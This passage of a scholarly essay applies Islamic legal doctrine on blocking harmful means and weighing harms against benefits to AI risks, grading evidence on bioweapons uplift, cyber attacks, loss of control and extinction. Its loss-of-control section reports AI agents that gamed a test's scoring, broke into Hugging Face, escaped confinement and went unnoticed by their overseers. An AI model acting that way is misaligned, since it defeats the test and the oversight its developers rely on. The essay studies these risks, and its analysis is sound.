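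A winemaker who buys grapes will probably make wine from them, so al-Shatibi classed the sale as likely harm, along with selling weapons during a civil war. He forbade both, partly because preponderant probability counts as knowledge in practical rulings and partly because the seller helps the buyer do wrong. Abdul Majid attributes the ban on such grape sales to the Malikis and Hanbalis, so the schools apparently disagreed even on this case.

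Jurists disagreed more openly about harm that is frequent but not predominant. The usual example is a sale on credit. A man sells goods for ten dirhams, payable in a month, and buys them back the same week for five dirhams in cash. The seller has his goods back, and the buyer has five dirhams now and must pay ten in a month, so the two sales amount to a loan at interest. But many people buy on credit because they need the goods and have no cash.

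Abu Hanifa and al-Shafi'i allowed the transaction. The law permits sales, and someone who wanted to forbid this one could show neither certainty nor probability that it concealed a loan. Malik forbade it, and *The Tenth Source* gives three reasons for his view:

- He looked at what happens in practice, where the abuse is common, and jurists prefer repelling harm to gaining benefit.
- The presumption that sales are permitted conflicts with the duty to protect people from injury, and the number of injuries tips the balance towards the duty.
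- The Prophet himself forbade things that often lead to wrongdoing without usually doing so, such as proposing marriage to a woman during her waiting period, when she might lie about whether the period was over.

The argument from the Prophet's practice is the most persuasive because it doesn't depend on a preference between two principles. A Shafi'i could reply that the Prophet, unlike a jurist, had authority to make new prohibitions. Al-Shatibi nevertheless thought the law as a whole rests on caution about what may lead to harm.

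Malik's position matters for AI because it lets a jurist forbid an act whose harm is less likely than not. But it does so because the harm recurs. Perhaps only a third of these credit sales conceal a loan, but over a year that may amount to thousands of concealed loans. Malik was not ruling on a single harm that might never occur.

### Measuring harm with statistics

Jurists have usually relied on their own judgment to decide whether an act leads to harm often enough to forbid it. Shamsuddin, who teaches at the International Islamic University Malaysia, thinks this makes their rulings inconsistent and proposes that they use statistics.

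His method has six steps. Researchers collect data on a permitted act and the forbidden outcome, check that the data are reliable, and describe them. They then test how strongly the act is associated with the outcome, and which other factors predict the outcome. Jurists interpret the results in light of Islamic law and decide whether to block the act.

He illustrates the method with a hypothetical social media platform that scholars fear will encourage illicit relationships. Researchers would ask a representative sample of Muslim users how they use the platform and whether they have done anything forbidden, then compare the answers with the platform's records where possible. If a particular feature was closely correlated with forbidden behaviour, scholars could recommend restricting it. If the platform as a whole seemed likely to cause harm, they could advise Muslims not to use it.

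This would improve on guessing. Shamsuddin mentions that a Malaysian mufti's office ruled against TikTok in 2020 because of its effect on morals, a claim that researchers could at least partly check. But he collected no data, so the method remains untested. His example depends on people admitting their sins to a researcher. A correlation also wouldn't show which caused which, because people who already wanted an illicit relationship might choose the platform for that purpose.

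The larger weakness is that a strong statistical association doesn't show that a harm is common. Suppose one in a thousand users does something forbidden without private messaging, and three in a thousand do with it. The feature triples the rate, and a large enough survey would easily detect the difference. But 997 in every thousand users with the feature do nothing forbidden, so al-Shatibi would probably still have called the harm rare.

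Shamsuddin says that jurists need clear thresholds but sets none. He doesn't say whether a harm should count as likely at 51 percent or 80 percent, or where rare ends and frequent begins. He cites the modern scholar Muhammad Hisham al-Burhani, who held that an act's tendency to lead to harm can be strong either because the harm is frequent or because it is very dangerous. Shamsuddin doesn't develop this point, but if al-Burhani is right, no single percentage can serve as the threshold, since it would have to be lower for a more dangerous outcome.

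### A harm that has never happened

Al-Shatibi's classes come from ordinary acts, such as digging wells and selling goods, that people repeat often enough to see how frequently harm follows. The frequency of human extinction caused by AI can't be observed, because it has never happened and no one would survive to record it. An engineered pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people would also be unprecedented. Applying the classes to such events extends the doctrine to a new kind of case.

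A jurist can call a harm certain without precedent if he understands how it would happen. He can condemn the well behind the door without statistics, even if it is the first ever dug in such a place, because he can see that the passage is dark, that people walk through it and that there is a hole in the floor. If engineers understood equally well how an AI system would escape control, he could call that harm certain before it had ever occurred. But experts dispute several steps of the argument, so he would have to judge how strong each one is.

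It is also unclear whether to assess the likelihood of harm for each conversation or for all conversations together. Suppose one conversation in ten million with an AI system gives real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Any single conversation is extremely unlikely to do so, but if people hold a hundred million conversations a day with the system, it gives such help about ten times a day, and the company that released it could expect this.

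Jurists let each farmer plant vines even though they knew that some of the world's grapes would end up as wine, which suggests that each act should be judged separately. But a farmer controls only his own vineyard, while the company's single decision to release the system makes all the conversations possible, so the decision to release is the right unit to judge. On this view, a developer can't call a harm rare just because it is unlikely with any one user.

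Al-Shatibi's classes are also hard to apply to very large harms. They cover deaths, since a fall into a well can kill, but his examples involve only a few deaths at a time. None describes a rare accident that would destroy a city. A jurist could conclude that the size of a harm does not affect its class, or that al-Shatibi never had to consider harms so large.

### Whether a larger harm needs less proof

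Abdul Majid follows al-Burhani in holding that a very high level of danger can justify forbidding an act. He adds that harm to many people is graver than harm to a few, and that damage to life is graver than damage to property. Together these claims come close to a rule that jurists should act on a lower probability when more lives are at stake. But Abdul Majid also defines blocking the means as requiring a strong supposition that the harm will follow, and he doesn't explain how far greater danger could lower that requirement.

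Ibn Taymiyya seems to have gone further. According to Shamsuddin, he held that jurists should forbid even acts that only occasionally lead to something forbidden, unless their benefits outweigh that risk. This rule would cover many rare harms, but not automatically those from AI, because AI systems have large benefits.

The most authoritative modern statement is ambiguous about unlikely catastrophes. *Sad Dharai (Blocking Means to Evil)* (1995) is a resolution by the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists attached to what is now the Organization of Islamic Cooperation. The council said that an act is permissible if it rarely leads to evil, and impermissible if the harm likely to result is greater than the benefit. An act with a one in a thousand chance of killing millions of people meets the condition for permission. It may also meet the condition for prohibition, depending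 on whether "likely" means that the harm must be probable or just refers to the harm that would follow if things went wrong.

'Izz al-Din ibn 'Abd al-Salam held that when two harms conflict, people should remove the weightier one, which makes the size of each harm relevant. A jurist could extend this rule to say that a huge harm deserves attention even when it is less probable than a small one. But that would go beyond the rule itself, and his remarks about merchants and farmers show that he didn't want people to give up ordinary benefits for fear of rare failures.

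Ordinary prudence offers better support. In *The Alchemy of Happiness*, al-Ghazali imagined a hungry man who is about to eat when someone tells him that a snake has spat venom on the food. The man would probably leave the food, even though his informant might be joking or lying. Al-Ghazali was urging people who doubted the next life to prepare for it anyway, not stating a rule of law, but he assumed that a sensible person acts on a weaker report when his life depends on it.

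Later Shafi'i manuals contain a similar rule. Muslims who can reach Mecca only by sea should make the pilgrimage if they will probably arrive safely. They may not sail if they will probably drown, or if drowning and arriving seem equally likely. An even chance counts only as doubt, but it is enough for a prohibition here because the passengers could die. This lowers the required likelihood of harm only slightly, since the rule would still allow a voyage with a one in ten chance of sinking.

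There is also reason to treat a catastrophe differently from a large number of accidents, because a community that tolerates rare accidents can learn from them. If someone falls into a well that seemed safe, the digger can pay compensation, fence the well and warn his neighbours. Nobody could do any of this after extinction, and survivors of a lesser catastrophe might manage only some of it.

Recent writers have used irreversible harm to connect Islamic law with the precautionary principle, which calls for action against a serious danger without waiting for scientific certainty. Semida, Al-Rawe and colleagues (2026), in *From Remedial to Preventive Justice*, argue that money can't restore a burned forest, and that AI makes it hard to trace a harm to whoever caused it, so courts should be able to stop dangerous activities before anyone suffers. They find an Islamic basis for this in blocking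 the means and in the Prophet's saying against inflicting harm. *A Comparative Analysis of the Precautionary Principle in Civil Liability* makes a similar case for Iranian law, where failing to exercise foresight could count as causing harm. Asadi and Khorsandiyan (2022), in *A Comparative Study of the Principle of Precaution in Modern Law*, also compare the principle with Iranian and Islamic law, and stress that it extends beyond inevitable dangers.

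These writers show that Islamic law allows people to prevent harm, which few jurists would deny. They have more trouble showing that it allows this when the harm is unlikely. Semida and colleagues accept precaution wherever a potential risk exists, but one of their classical examples sets a higher standard. Jurists could stop a man from using his land in a way that would bring down his neighbour's wall only if serious damage was certain or likely. The example supports acting before damage occurs, but not when the chance of damage is remote.

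### Why imagined disasters are not enough

If a large enough harm could justify a prohibition however unlikely the harm was, anyone could forbid any act by imagining a disaster that might follow from it. A villager might object to a new well because a child who drinks from it could grow up to start a world war. Nobody can prove him wrong, but another villager could object to leaving the well undug because a child who dies of thirst might have grown up to prevent that war. The two imagined disasters are equally large and equally unsupported, yet they lead to opposite rulings.

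People can imagine catastrophic harms from either building or delaying an AI system. One person imagines that a new system will kill everyone. Another imagines a future plague that only such a system could cure, and concludes that delaying it would kill everyone. Philosophers outside the Islamic tradition have raised similar problems. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* records complaints that such principles are too vague to guide action, paralyse decisions and encourage irrational fear. Shamsuddin reports a similar warning from Egypt's state fatwa office, that jurists who too readily block means (forbid lawful acts that could lead to harm) may lead people to give up permitted, recommended or even obligatory acts.

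The maxim about conjecture exists to prevent this, and it has no exception for large harms. Adding an exception for every disaster someone can describe would leave little of the maxim, even though most maxims admit exceptions, as Dar al-Ifta's *Islamic Legal Maxims* explains.

Jurists use the word "conjecture" in two senses that are better kept separate. Sometimes it means the less likely of two outcomes, and sometimes a possibility with no real evidence behind it. The neighbour who complains about the high window has no evidence of danger, only the knowledge that someone could reach it with a ladder. If he had twice seen the owner carry a ladder towards the window at dusk, he might still think the owner was probably mending his roof. But he would then have some evidence of danger, and a judge could reasonably ask about the ladder.

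On this reading, a jurist would first ask whether there was evidence for a feared harm, however many deaths it might involve. If there was, the size of the harm could affect how probable it had to be. A one in twenty chance of catastrophe might justify action if the estimate rested on experiments and a mechanism engineers understood, but would not if somebody had made it up. Even with such evidence, the same chance of a spoiled harvest might not be enough. No classical jurist laid down this two-part test, and someone who defined conjecture strictly as the less likely outcome would reject it. He would then have to let a ship sail with all of humanity aboard as long as it was slightly more likely to arrive than to sink.

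The test also limits what a weakly supported warning can justify. Al-Ghazali's hungry man loses one meal by believing the report about the snake, and he can find other food. If he refused every dish that could conceivably be poisoned, he would starve. Likewise, a jurist could require safety tests when the evidence is too weak to justify a ban.

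## Which AI dangers are more than conjecture

Jurists cannot use a legal maxim to determine whether there is real evidence for a feared harm, because that is a question of fact. They answer it in a separate step, called verifying the case (tahqiq al-manat), in which they check whether a situation has the feature a rule depends on.

Al-Ghazali's example comes from the pilgrimage. Qur'an 5:95 requires a pilgrim who kills wild game to offer a comparable domestic animal, as judged by two just men. The verse establishes this duty, but people have to compare the animals to work out that a cow is the equivalent of a wild ass. Similarly, a jurist may know that he should forbid an act that will probably kill many people, but not know whether releasing a particular AI system is such an act.

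Al-Shatibi held that this kind of reasoning can never stop, because new cases keep arising, and that it often requires no legal learning. A jurist who has mastered the law of sale may still need a trader to tell him whether a piece of cloth is flawed. Ghaly (2022) reports that Muslim scholars want a new issue to be understood correctly before anyone issues a fatwa on it, and he describes biomedical scientists as "co-muftis". Councils of jurists already take most of their medical knowledge from physicians and seldom check it. Relying on experts in this way would be riskier with AI, because AI researchers disagree about the main facts.

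### Experts as witnesses

Islamic courts have long used evidence from people other than the standard two reliable male witnesses. Islamic Law Blog's *Knowledge in the Islamic Court* (2026) mentions midwives and other female experts, and large groups of people whom a court would not have trusted individually. Jurists disagreed about whether an expert's report is testimony, which normally requires two witnesses, or a separate kind of evidence that requires only one expert.

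Jurists also had to decide what to do when experts disagree. A man with a dangerous illness may give away no more than a third of his property, so a court sometimes has to establish whether an illness was dangerous. Later Shafi'i manuals credit al-Mawardi (d. 1058) with a rule for when physicians contradict each other. The court follows the most learned of them, then the majority, and then whoever says the illness is dangerous, since he may have noticed something obscure that the others missed.

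This rule is hard to apply to AI because it's unclear who the most learned are. People who build AI systems know most about how the systems behave, while professional forecasters have better records of predicting events. Al-Mawardi's physicians had seen other patients with the same disease, but neither of these groups has a record on the question that matters here. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts can't have a track record of predicting artificial general intelligence, so nobody can tell how well calibrated they are.

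Jurists also distrust a witness who stands to gain from his testimony. Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* reports that some sceptics suspect frightening warnings make AI look powerful and worth investing in, at a time when OpenAI and Anthropic expect to sell shares to the public. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited the same suspicion in an interview described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, because the company pays her. But a company that admits its own system caused harm has much less to gain. Islamic law treats an admission (iqrar) as strong evidence against the person who makes it, and a jurist could reasonably trust a developer's account of its own failures more than its predictions about future systems.

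Muslim scholars treat a report as certain if so many people pass it on independently that they couldn't have agreed on a lie. They usually also require the report to concern something people saw or heard, not something they inferred. By that standard, a thousand researchers signing a letter about extinction from AI doesn't make it certain, because none of them has observed it.

The independence of sources also matters. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put one survey question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and their answers converged on 10 percent. These answers are not independent judgments, so a jurist should treat them as closer to one unverified report than to 241 separate ones.

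Few jurists, if any, have graded AI dangers one by one. This section applies the classical grades of belief to recent evidence, and a jurist could dispute any of the resulting grades.

### Biological weapons

The best evidence about amateurs comes from a randomized trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices a series of synthetic biology laboratory tasks that have both peaceful and dangerous uses. They ran the trial because AI models already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge, but those tests don't measure the manual skills that laboratory work also requires. Of the novices with AI help, 5.2 percent completed the work, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it.

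This result is only partly reassuring. If the two groups were about equal in size, roughly four people succeeded in one and five in the other, too few to rule out a modest effect in either direction. The models also dated from mid-2025.

Newer models seem considerably better at writing laboratory protocols, though someone still has to be able to carry them out. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, scored the feasibility of the models' protocols on a ten-point scale. Protocols for bacteria and viruses passed the institute's threshold of five during 2025, and those for bacteria came close to nine by 2026. Protocols for toxic chemicals scored lower but also passed the threshold by 2026.

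In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though it did not think the model had crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is the developer's own assessment, and ordinary users get a version with safeguards.

A jurist could therefore hold it preponderantly probable that the strongest models, without safeguards, would help a well-funded group with trained staff. Whether they would help a novice is nearer to doubt, because the largest public randomized trial on the question, by Hong and colleagues, found no benefit but used models that are now out of date.

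Even with this help, someone who wanted to cause an epidemic that killed millions would have to obtain the materials, make the pathogen and spread it. Eric Xing, a computer scientist with a doctorate in microbiology, argues in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that the process would probably fail, because one mistake in the sequence, temperature or surroundings ruins it. Such an epidemic is therefore the less likely outcome, and jurists who define conjecture as the less likely outcome would call it conjecture. But researchers understand how it could happen and can test parts of the process, so it isn't conjecture in the sense of a possibility with no evidence behind it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who often warns about advanced AI, told AFP that he thinks misuse by people is the greater risk over the next year or two.

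### Cyber attacks

AI systems have already broken into a real company. In July 2026, during a test at OpenAI, about 700 of the company's AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to SMARTmania's summary, they found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored and get around it. Since OpenAI acknowledges the attack and outside researchers have examined it, a jurist can be certain that AI systems can carry out such intrusions.

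In September, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under the company's own safety rules. The rating measures what the model could do, not how often people will use it to do harm.

The financial harm is easier to grade than the harm to life. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) cites FBI figures showing that reported losses from cyber-enabled crime rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. AI did not cause all of these losses. The institute's median expert expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progressed slowly and $70 billion if it progressed rapidly, so experts think better AI will make the problem worse. It is preponderantly probable that AI-assisted crime will continue to cause large losses of property.

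Estimates for more serious attacks often combine money and lives. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if people carried on as usual. NDTV Profit reports an average of 21 percent for weapons and cyber attacks. A catastrophe was defined as either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A jurist can't use these percentages as estimates of danger to life, because a stock market crash that cost investors $100 billion would count as a catastrophe for damaging property, even though it might kill nobody.

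The same difficulty affects another forecast by the institute's panel, in which the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The forecasters most often expected it to come from cyber attacks or errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. A jurist who trusted this estimate could hold a probable belief that such an event will happen, but 62 percent is not a strong leaning, and many of the events it covers would be accidents rather than attacks.

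A blackout that lasted for weeks and killed thousands of patients would be worse than anything in this record. Nobody has shown that it is likely, but it depends on fewer unproven steps than an engineered epidemic, because attackers can already enter protected networks and people know what happens to hospitals without power. It belongs below probable belief but above an unsupported guess, and a regulator could justify ranking it higher by showing that a particular grid was easy to enter.

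### Loss of control

The Hugging Face attack is also the clearest evidence that developers can lose control of AI agents. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, the OpenAI researchers running the test didn't know about the breach. Other AI companies later disclosed similar incidents.

The agents clearly acted against human direction in July, but they did not permanently escape correction. People contained them, although Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* reports that Hugging Face needed another company's AI tool to do it. Prothom Alo adds that OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August and resumed under tighter controls. OpenAI could not have done this if it had permanently lost control of its systems.

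Temporary loss of control is certain, while permanent loss is a prediction. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, called the risk from present models low, though he thinks future AI might kill everyone. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, but a jurist can't tell from that phrase whether Christiano thinks it likely.

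Many warnings depend on AI systems improving themselves faster than people can follow. Some systems can already propose and test changes to themselves, including changes that make them better at improving. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) accepts this but argues that such results don't by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. Researchers are divided. In a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 30.4 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3 percent found it somewhat plausible. The poll was small, and respondents who found this plausible may not believe it will happen.

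Permanent loss of control therefore ranks at about the level of doubt or below it. A jurist who gives most weight to the views of the people closest to the systems might call it doubt, but one who wants evidence for each step would rank it lower, because no AI system is known to have resisted correction for long outside a test.

### Whether small incidents point to large ones

Before a jurist uses a small incident as evidence of a large one, he needs to know whether the two have the same cause. A wall that drops bricks onto a road will probably fall, because the same decay loosens the bricks and weakens the wall, but the fallen bricks are not evidence that the hillside behind the wall will slide.

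The July attack supports part of the argument that people could lose control of AI. The agents pursued a goal by means nobody had authorized, left the space meant to confine them, and cooperated in large numbers. People who worry about loss of control had long predicted such behaviour, and investigators have now observed it. The attack provides little evidence about the later steps, in which AI systems would have to defeat determined attempts to shut them down, hold on to money and computers, and act effectively in the physical world. Jurists reject an analogy between cases that differ in a relevant respect, and whether people can regain control is surely relevant.

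One reply is that small events can show how often large ones occur. Geologists estimate the frequency of major earthquakes partly from minor ones, because the two occur in a fairly regular ratio. Nobody has established such a ratio for AI incidents, and there may not be one, since engineers change the systems and the safeguards every few months.

Small incidents can make a disaster less likely. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's participants expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, while others were less hopeful. The July attack fits either view, because OpenAI tightened its controls but kept developing more capable models.

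These incidents are good evidence that AI agents will cause more harm of the same kind, some of it worse. If agents can break into one company to cheat on a test, a jurist has reason to expect that others will damage a hospital's network for some equally trivial purpose. The evidence weakens as the predicted harm depends on more steps that nobody has observed.

### Extinction

The most widely quoted estimates come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its main question in 2023, as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), was how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or an equally lasting and "severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5 percent. In the latest survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median was 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent,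 according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

The wording matters to a jurist because the question combines death with disempowerment. A researcher who expected AI to leave everyone alive and comfortable but powerless could answer 90 percent. The survey therefore can't establish how likely researchers consider a threat to life.

The survey is also weakened by its 10 percent response rate, with 2,052 replies from 19,874 addresses. The group that ran it thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. Small changes in wording can also alter the answers drastically. The researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the date moved to 2098 when they were asked about the automation of every occupation.

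The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel only about deaths. The panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period would die by the end of that period. The table shows the median answers. The figures that assume no particular rate of progress come from Insider.gr. Superforecasters are people with strong records of predicting events.

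| Group and assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, no assumption about AI progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, no assumption about AI progress | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

If AI killed everyone within five years, that would count as such a catastrophe, so the same forecasters can't consistently give rapid extinction a higher probability than these figures. The figures don't cover a slow decline over several generations.

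Some people who work on AI give much higher estimates. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. This is at least five times the panel's median for a lesser catastrophe over a longer period. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has said about 50 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, called 10 percent within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) also quotes him as saying that nobody knows how to estimate it. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told Canada's House of Commons in March that models able to evade human control were on the horizon, which doesn't by itself imply that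 everyone will die.

Under al-Mawardi's rule, the majority would prevail if nobody could agree on who was most learned. Portfolio reports that only 26 percent of AI Impacts' respondents gave the worst outcomes a chance of 25 percent or more, so most of them consider those outcomes less likely than not. The preference for the alarmed physician applies only when neither learning nor numbers settle the matter. Even then, the reason for preferring him is that he may have noticed something in a patient whom everyone can examine. Russell told AFP that existential fears don't concern current AI systems, so the systems that people fear don't exist yet and nobody can examine them.

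Some critics would place extinction lower still. Hussein Abbass, a professor of computing in Canberra, calls percentages of this sort "absolutely unscientific", though he also described the July attack as a seismic shift in cybersecurity and called for urgent action. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, objects that a scientific claim must be open to disproof and that the prediction of extinction is not. If she is right, the prediction is conjecture in both senses of the word, because extinction is the less likely outcome and nothing could count as evidence for or against the prediction.

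Khlaaf's objection is strongest against the claim as a whole. People can test some of its parts, such as whether AI agents escape confinement or help with dangerous biology, and the results on both have become more worrying. The step from disaster to extinction is much harder to test. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the collapse of civilization doesn't entail extinction. People live in many places, some depend little on modern infrastructure, and a process that destroyed the world's institutions would need a further mechanism to kill the survivors. Nate Soares, who considers extinction the most likely outcome, suggests that an AI system might make its own life forms in an automated laboratory, but nobody has demonstrated this.

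A jurist should therefore class extinction as the less likely outcome. There is evidence for the early steps towards it, but the last step rests on contested inference. The fear of extinction is better founded than the villager's fear that a child who drinks from a new well might one day start a world war, but much less well founded than the fear of another cyber attack.

This placement could change quickly. AI Impacts' respondents answered in December 2024 and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026, both before the attack on Hugging Face. If the same people answered the same questions now, jurists could see how much the attack had changed expert opinion.

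## Weighing a possible catastrophe against present benefits

A jurist who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely but not fanciful still has to decide what people should give up to prevent it. That may include more than money, because the AI systems that could cause a disaster might also help researchers find medicines, and sick people could die if governments held the systems back.

Jurists approach such choices by weighing benefits and harms (fiqh al-muwazanat, a modern name for a collection of older rules). Classical jurists wrote these rules with wine, medicine and war in mind. AbuTaleb and colleagues have applied the rules to AI, but not to catastrophe, so most of what follows extends them to a new case.

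### Preventing harm before securing benefit

The best-known rule is that preventing harm takes precedence over securing benefit. Jurists usually support it with Qur'an 2:219, which says that wine and gambling contain great sin and some benefit for people, but the sin is greater than the benefit.

The verse condemns wine because its harm is greater than its benefit, which doesn't imply that every harm outweighs every benefit. The Egyptian jurist Yusuf al-Qaradawi (d. 2022) starts from this comparison in *Fi Fiqh al-Awlawiyyat*, his book on the jurisprudence of priorities. He writes that jurists must forbid an act if its harm is greater, and that if its benefit is greater, they permit it and disregard the harm. He then states the maxim and completes it with three rules. People may accept a small harm for a great benefit, and a passing harm for a lasting benefit. They should not give up an assured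 benefit because of an imagined harm.

On this view, the maxim matters most when the harm and the benefit are close in weight. Without the added rules, it would forbid surgery, since every operation injures the patient.

AbuTaleb and colleagues apply the maxim more strictly. They imagine an AI system that could improve education but might expose children to harmful content, and they prioritize preventing the exposure. They don't ask how much the children would learn or how many would see the content, both of which a jurist who followed al-Qaradawi would want to know.

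The maxim also depends on what a jurist calls a harm. Al-Ghazali defined benefit, in its basic sense, as either gaining something useful or averting something harmful. A vaccine does both, and according to Shaham (2020), in *Legal Maxims (qawāʿid fiqhiyya) in Yūsuf al-Qaraḍāwī’s Jurisprudence and Fatwas*, al-Qaradawi cited the maxim to argue that parents must vaccinate their children against polio. So the maxim can favour adopting a technology when disease is the harm, and doesn't always favour caution.

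### When a greater benefit prevails

'Izz al-Din ibn 'Abd al-Salam held that when people can't separate a benefit from a harm, they should decide according to whichever is greater. Al-Qaradawi quotes a passage in which Ibn 'Abd al-Salam compares this reasoning to medicine. Physicians treat the more dangerous of two illnesses and tolerate the other. If a physician can't tell which is more dangerous, he must not act until he can.

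That advice is hard to follow when waiting also harms people. An official who postpones a decision about an AI system until he knows more has already chosen to delay it. Ibn 'Abd al-Salam's rule gives him a reason to investigate quickly, but it doesn't determine what should happen in the meantime.

In *Weighing Between Evils and Goods*, Hatem al-Haj (2025) translated Ibn Taymiyya's chapter on conflicts between good and evil deeds, with a commentary, for the Assembly of Muslim Jurists of America. Ibn Taymiyya contrasts a starving man, who must eat carrion, with a sick man who wants to take an impure medicine. The sick man may not take it, because other treatments might work as well and he can't be sure that this one will cure him.

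Al-Haj thinks the second reason has weakened since the fourteenth century, because insulin and some antibiotics work with near certainty. He notes that later jurists, including Ibn Ashur, allowed impure medicines for patients who definitely need them and have no alternative. Because medicine had improved, these jurists could reach a different answer by applying the old rule.

Ibn Taymiyya concluded that people may tolerate a harm when that is the only way to avert a worse one or to gain a benefit that outweighs it. They may give up a good deed if doing it would make them lose a better one or cause a harm greater than the good.

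He also observed that people in a drought regard rain as a mercy, even though some will use the crops to strengthen their injustice. This is a good reply to anyone who would forbid AI merely because criminals use it, but a weaker one to someone who fears extinction, because the crops only help wrongdoers do what they already do.

All this resembles utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall results. Al-Haj denies that they are the same, because murder and rape remain forbidden even under duress and nobody may save himself by sacrificing someone else. He also quotes Ibn Daqiq al-'Id (d. 1302), who held that reason can't establish the number, size and rank of benefits and harms without help from revelation.

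This is a serious objection to settling AI policy by arithmetic, but numbers can still be useful. Ibn 'Abd al-Salam thought that people learn about most worldly benefits and harms through experience, custom and sound estimates, and deaths are surely a worldly harm.

### Tier, scope and certainty

The Syrian jurist Muhammad Sa'id Ramadan al-Buti (d. 2013) compared interests by their tier (necessity, need or embellishment), their scope (how many people they reach) and how certain a jurist can be that the benefit or harm will follow.

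The three tests often conflict, so a jurist needs to know which comes first. Al-Fawaz and Samma'i (2007) use nearly the same three in *Kulliyyat al-tarjih bayn al-masalih al-mutazahima*, an Arabic study of competing interests. They report agreement that a necessity comes before a need, but the order of the other two tests is less settled. Their summary lists scope before likelihood, but they discuss likelihood first, so they don't seem to regard the list as a strict ranking.

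They also quote al-Buti, who relies on probable interests because the law generally treats a sign that something is probably present as if it were the thing itself. This reason does not support relying on an interest that is merely possible.

In one example, a pregnant woman may end her pregnancy if a reliable doctor establishes that continuing it would kill her. Both lives belong to the same tier of interests, the necessities, so the decision depends on certainty. The woman's life takes priority because it is an assured interest, while the life of the fetus is only an expected one.

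### Present benefits and later harms

Al-Qaradawi also ranked interests by time, preferring a strong future benefit to a weak present one. Hassan, in *Yusuf al-Qaradawi's Jurisprudence of Priorities*, describes the purpose of al-Qaradawi's system as reducing excess and negligence in legal reasoning. But the rule about time leaves jurists a lot of freedom to decide which benefits are strong and which are weak.

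Shaham describes a fatwa that illustrates the difficulty. Al-Qaradawi forbade Palestinian citizens of Israel to stand for the Israeli parliament. He admitted that as members they could fight for their minority rights, but he thought they would do more harm in the end because taking part would implicitly recognize the state's legitimacy. He supported this with the maxim on preventing harm and the rule that a lasting benefit comes before a short-lived one.

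The benefit was immediate, while the harm was a political forecast. Someone who disagreed could have quoted al-Qaradawi's own rule against giving up an assured benefit for an imagined harm. He evidently didn't consider this harm imaginary, but that judgment didn't come from the rules themselves.

Shaham also recounts al-Qaradawi's dispute with the Saudi mufti Bin Baz over the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization. Bin Baz accepted the agreement and al-Qaradawi rejected it. Al-Qaradawi said that they disagreed about the political situation, not about the law. Two jurists could similarly accept the same maxims and reach opposite rulings on AI because only one of them believes the engineers' warnings.

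Jurists also disagree about how much authority the maxims have. Al-Qarafi thought a jurist could use them to justify a ruling on a new case. According to Shaham, modern jurists mostly treat them as general guidance. A ruling on AI that relied only on maxims would therefore persuade some jurists much more than others.

### The Yaqeen Institute's method

The paper that AbuTaleb and colleagues wrote for the Yaqeen Institute in June 2026 turns these rules into a procedure for judging AI. They distinguish three kinds of balancing:

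- **Benefit against benefit:** a Muslim school can afford either an AI tutor or a tool that helps to preserve Arabic.
- **Harm against harm:** a country must either ban facial recognition, which could hamper legitimate police work, or allow it and risk the persecution of minorities.
- **Benefit against harm:** the same social media algorithm connects Muslims with scholars and spreads misinformation about Islam.

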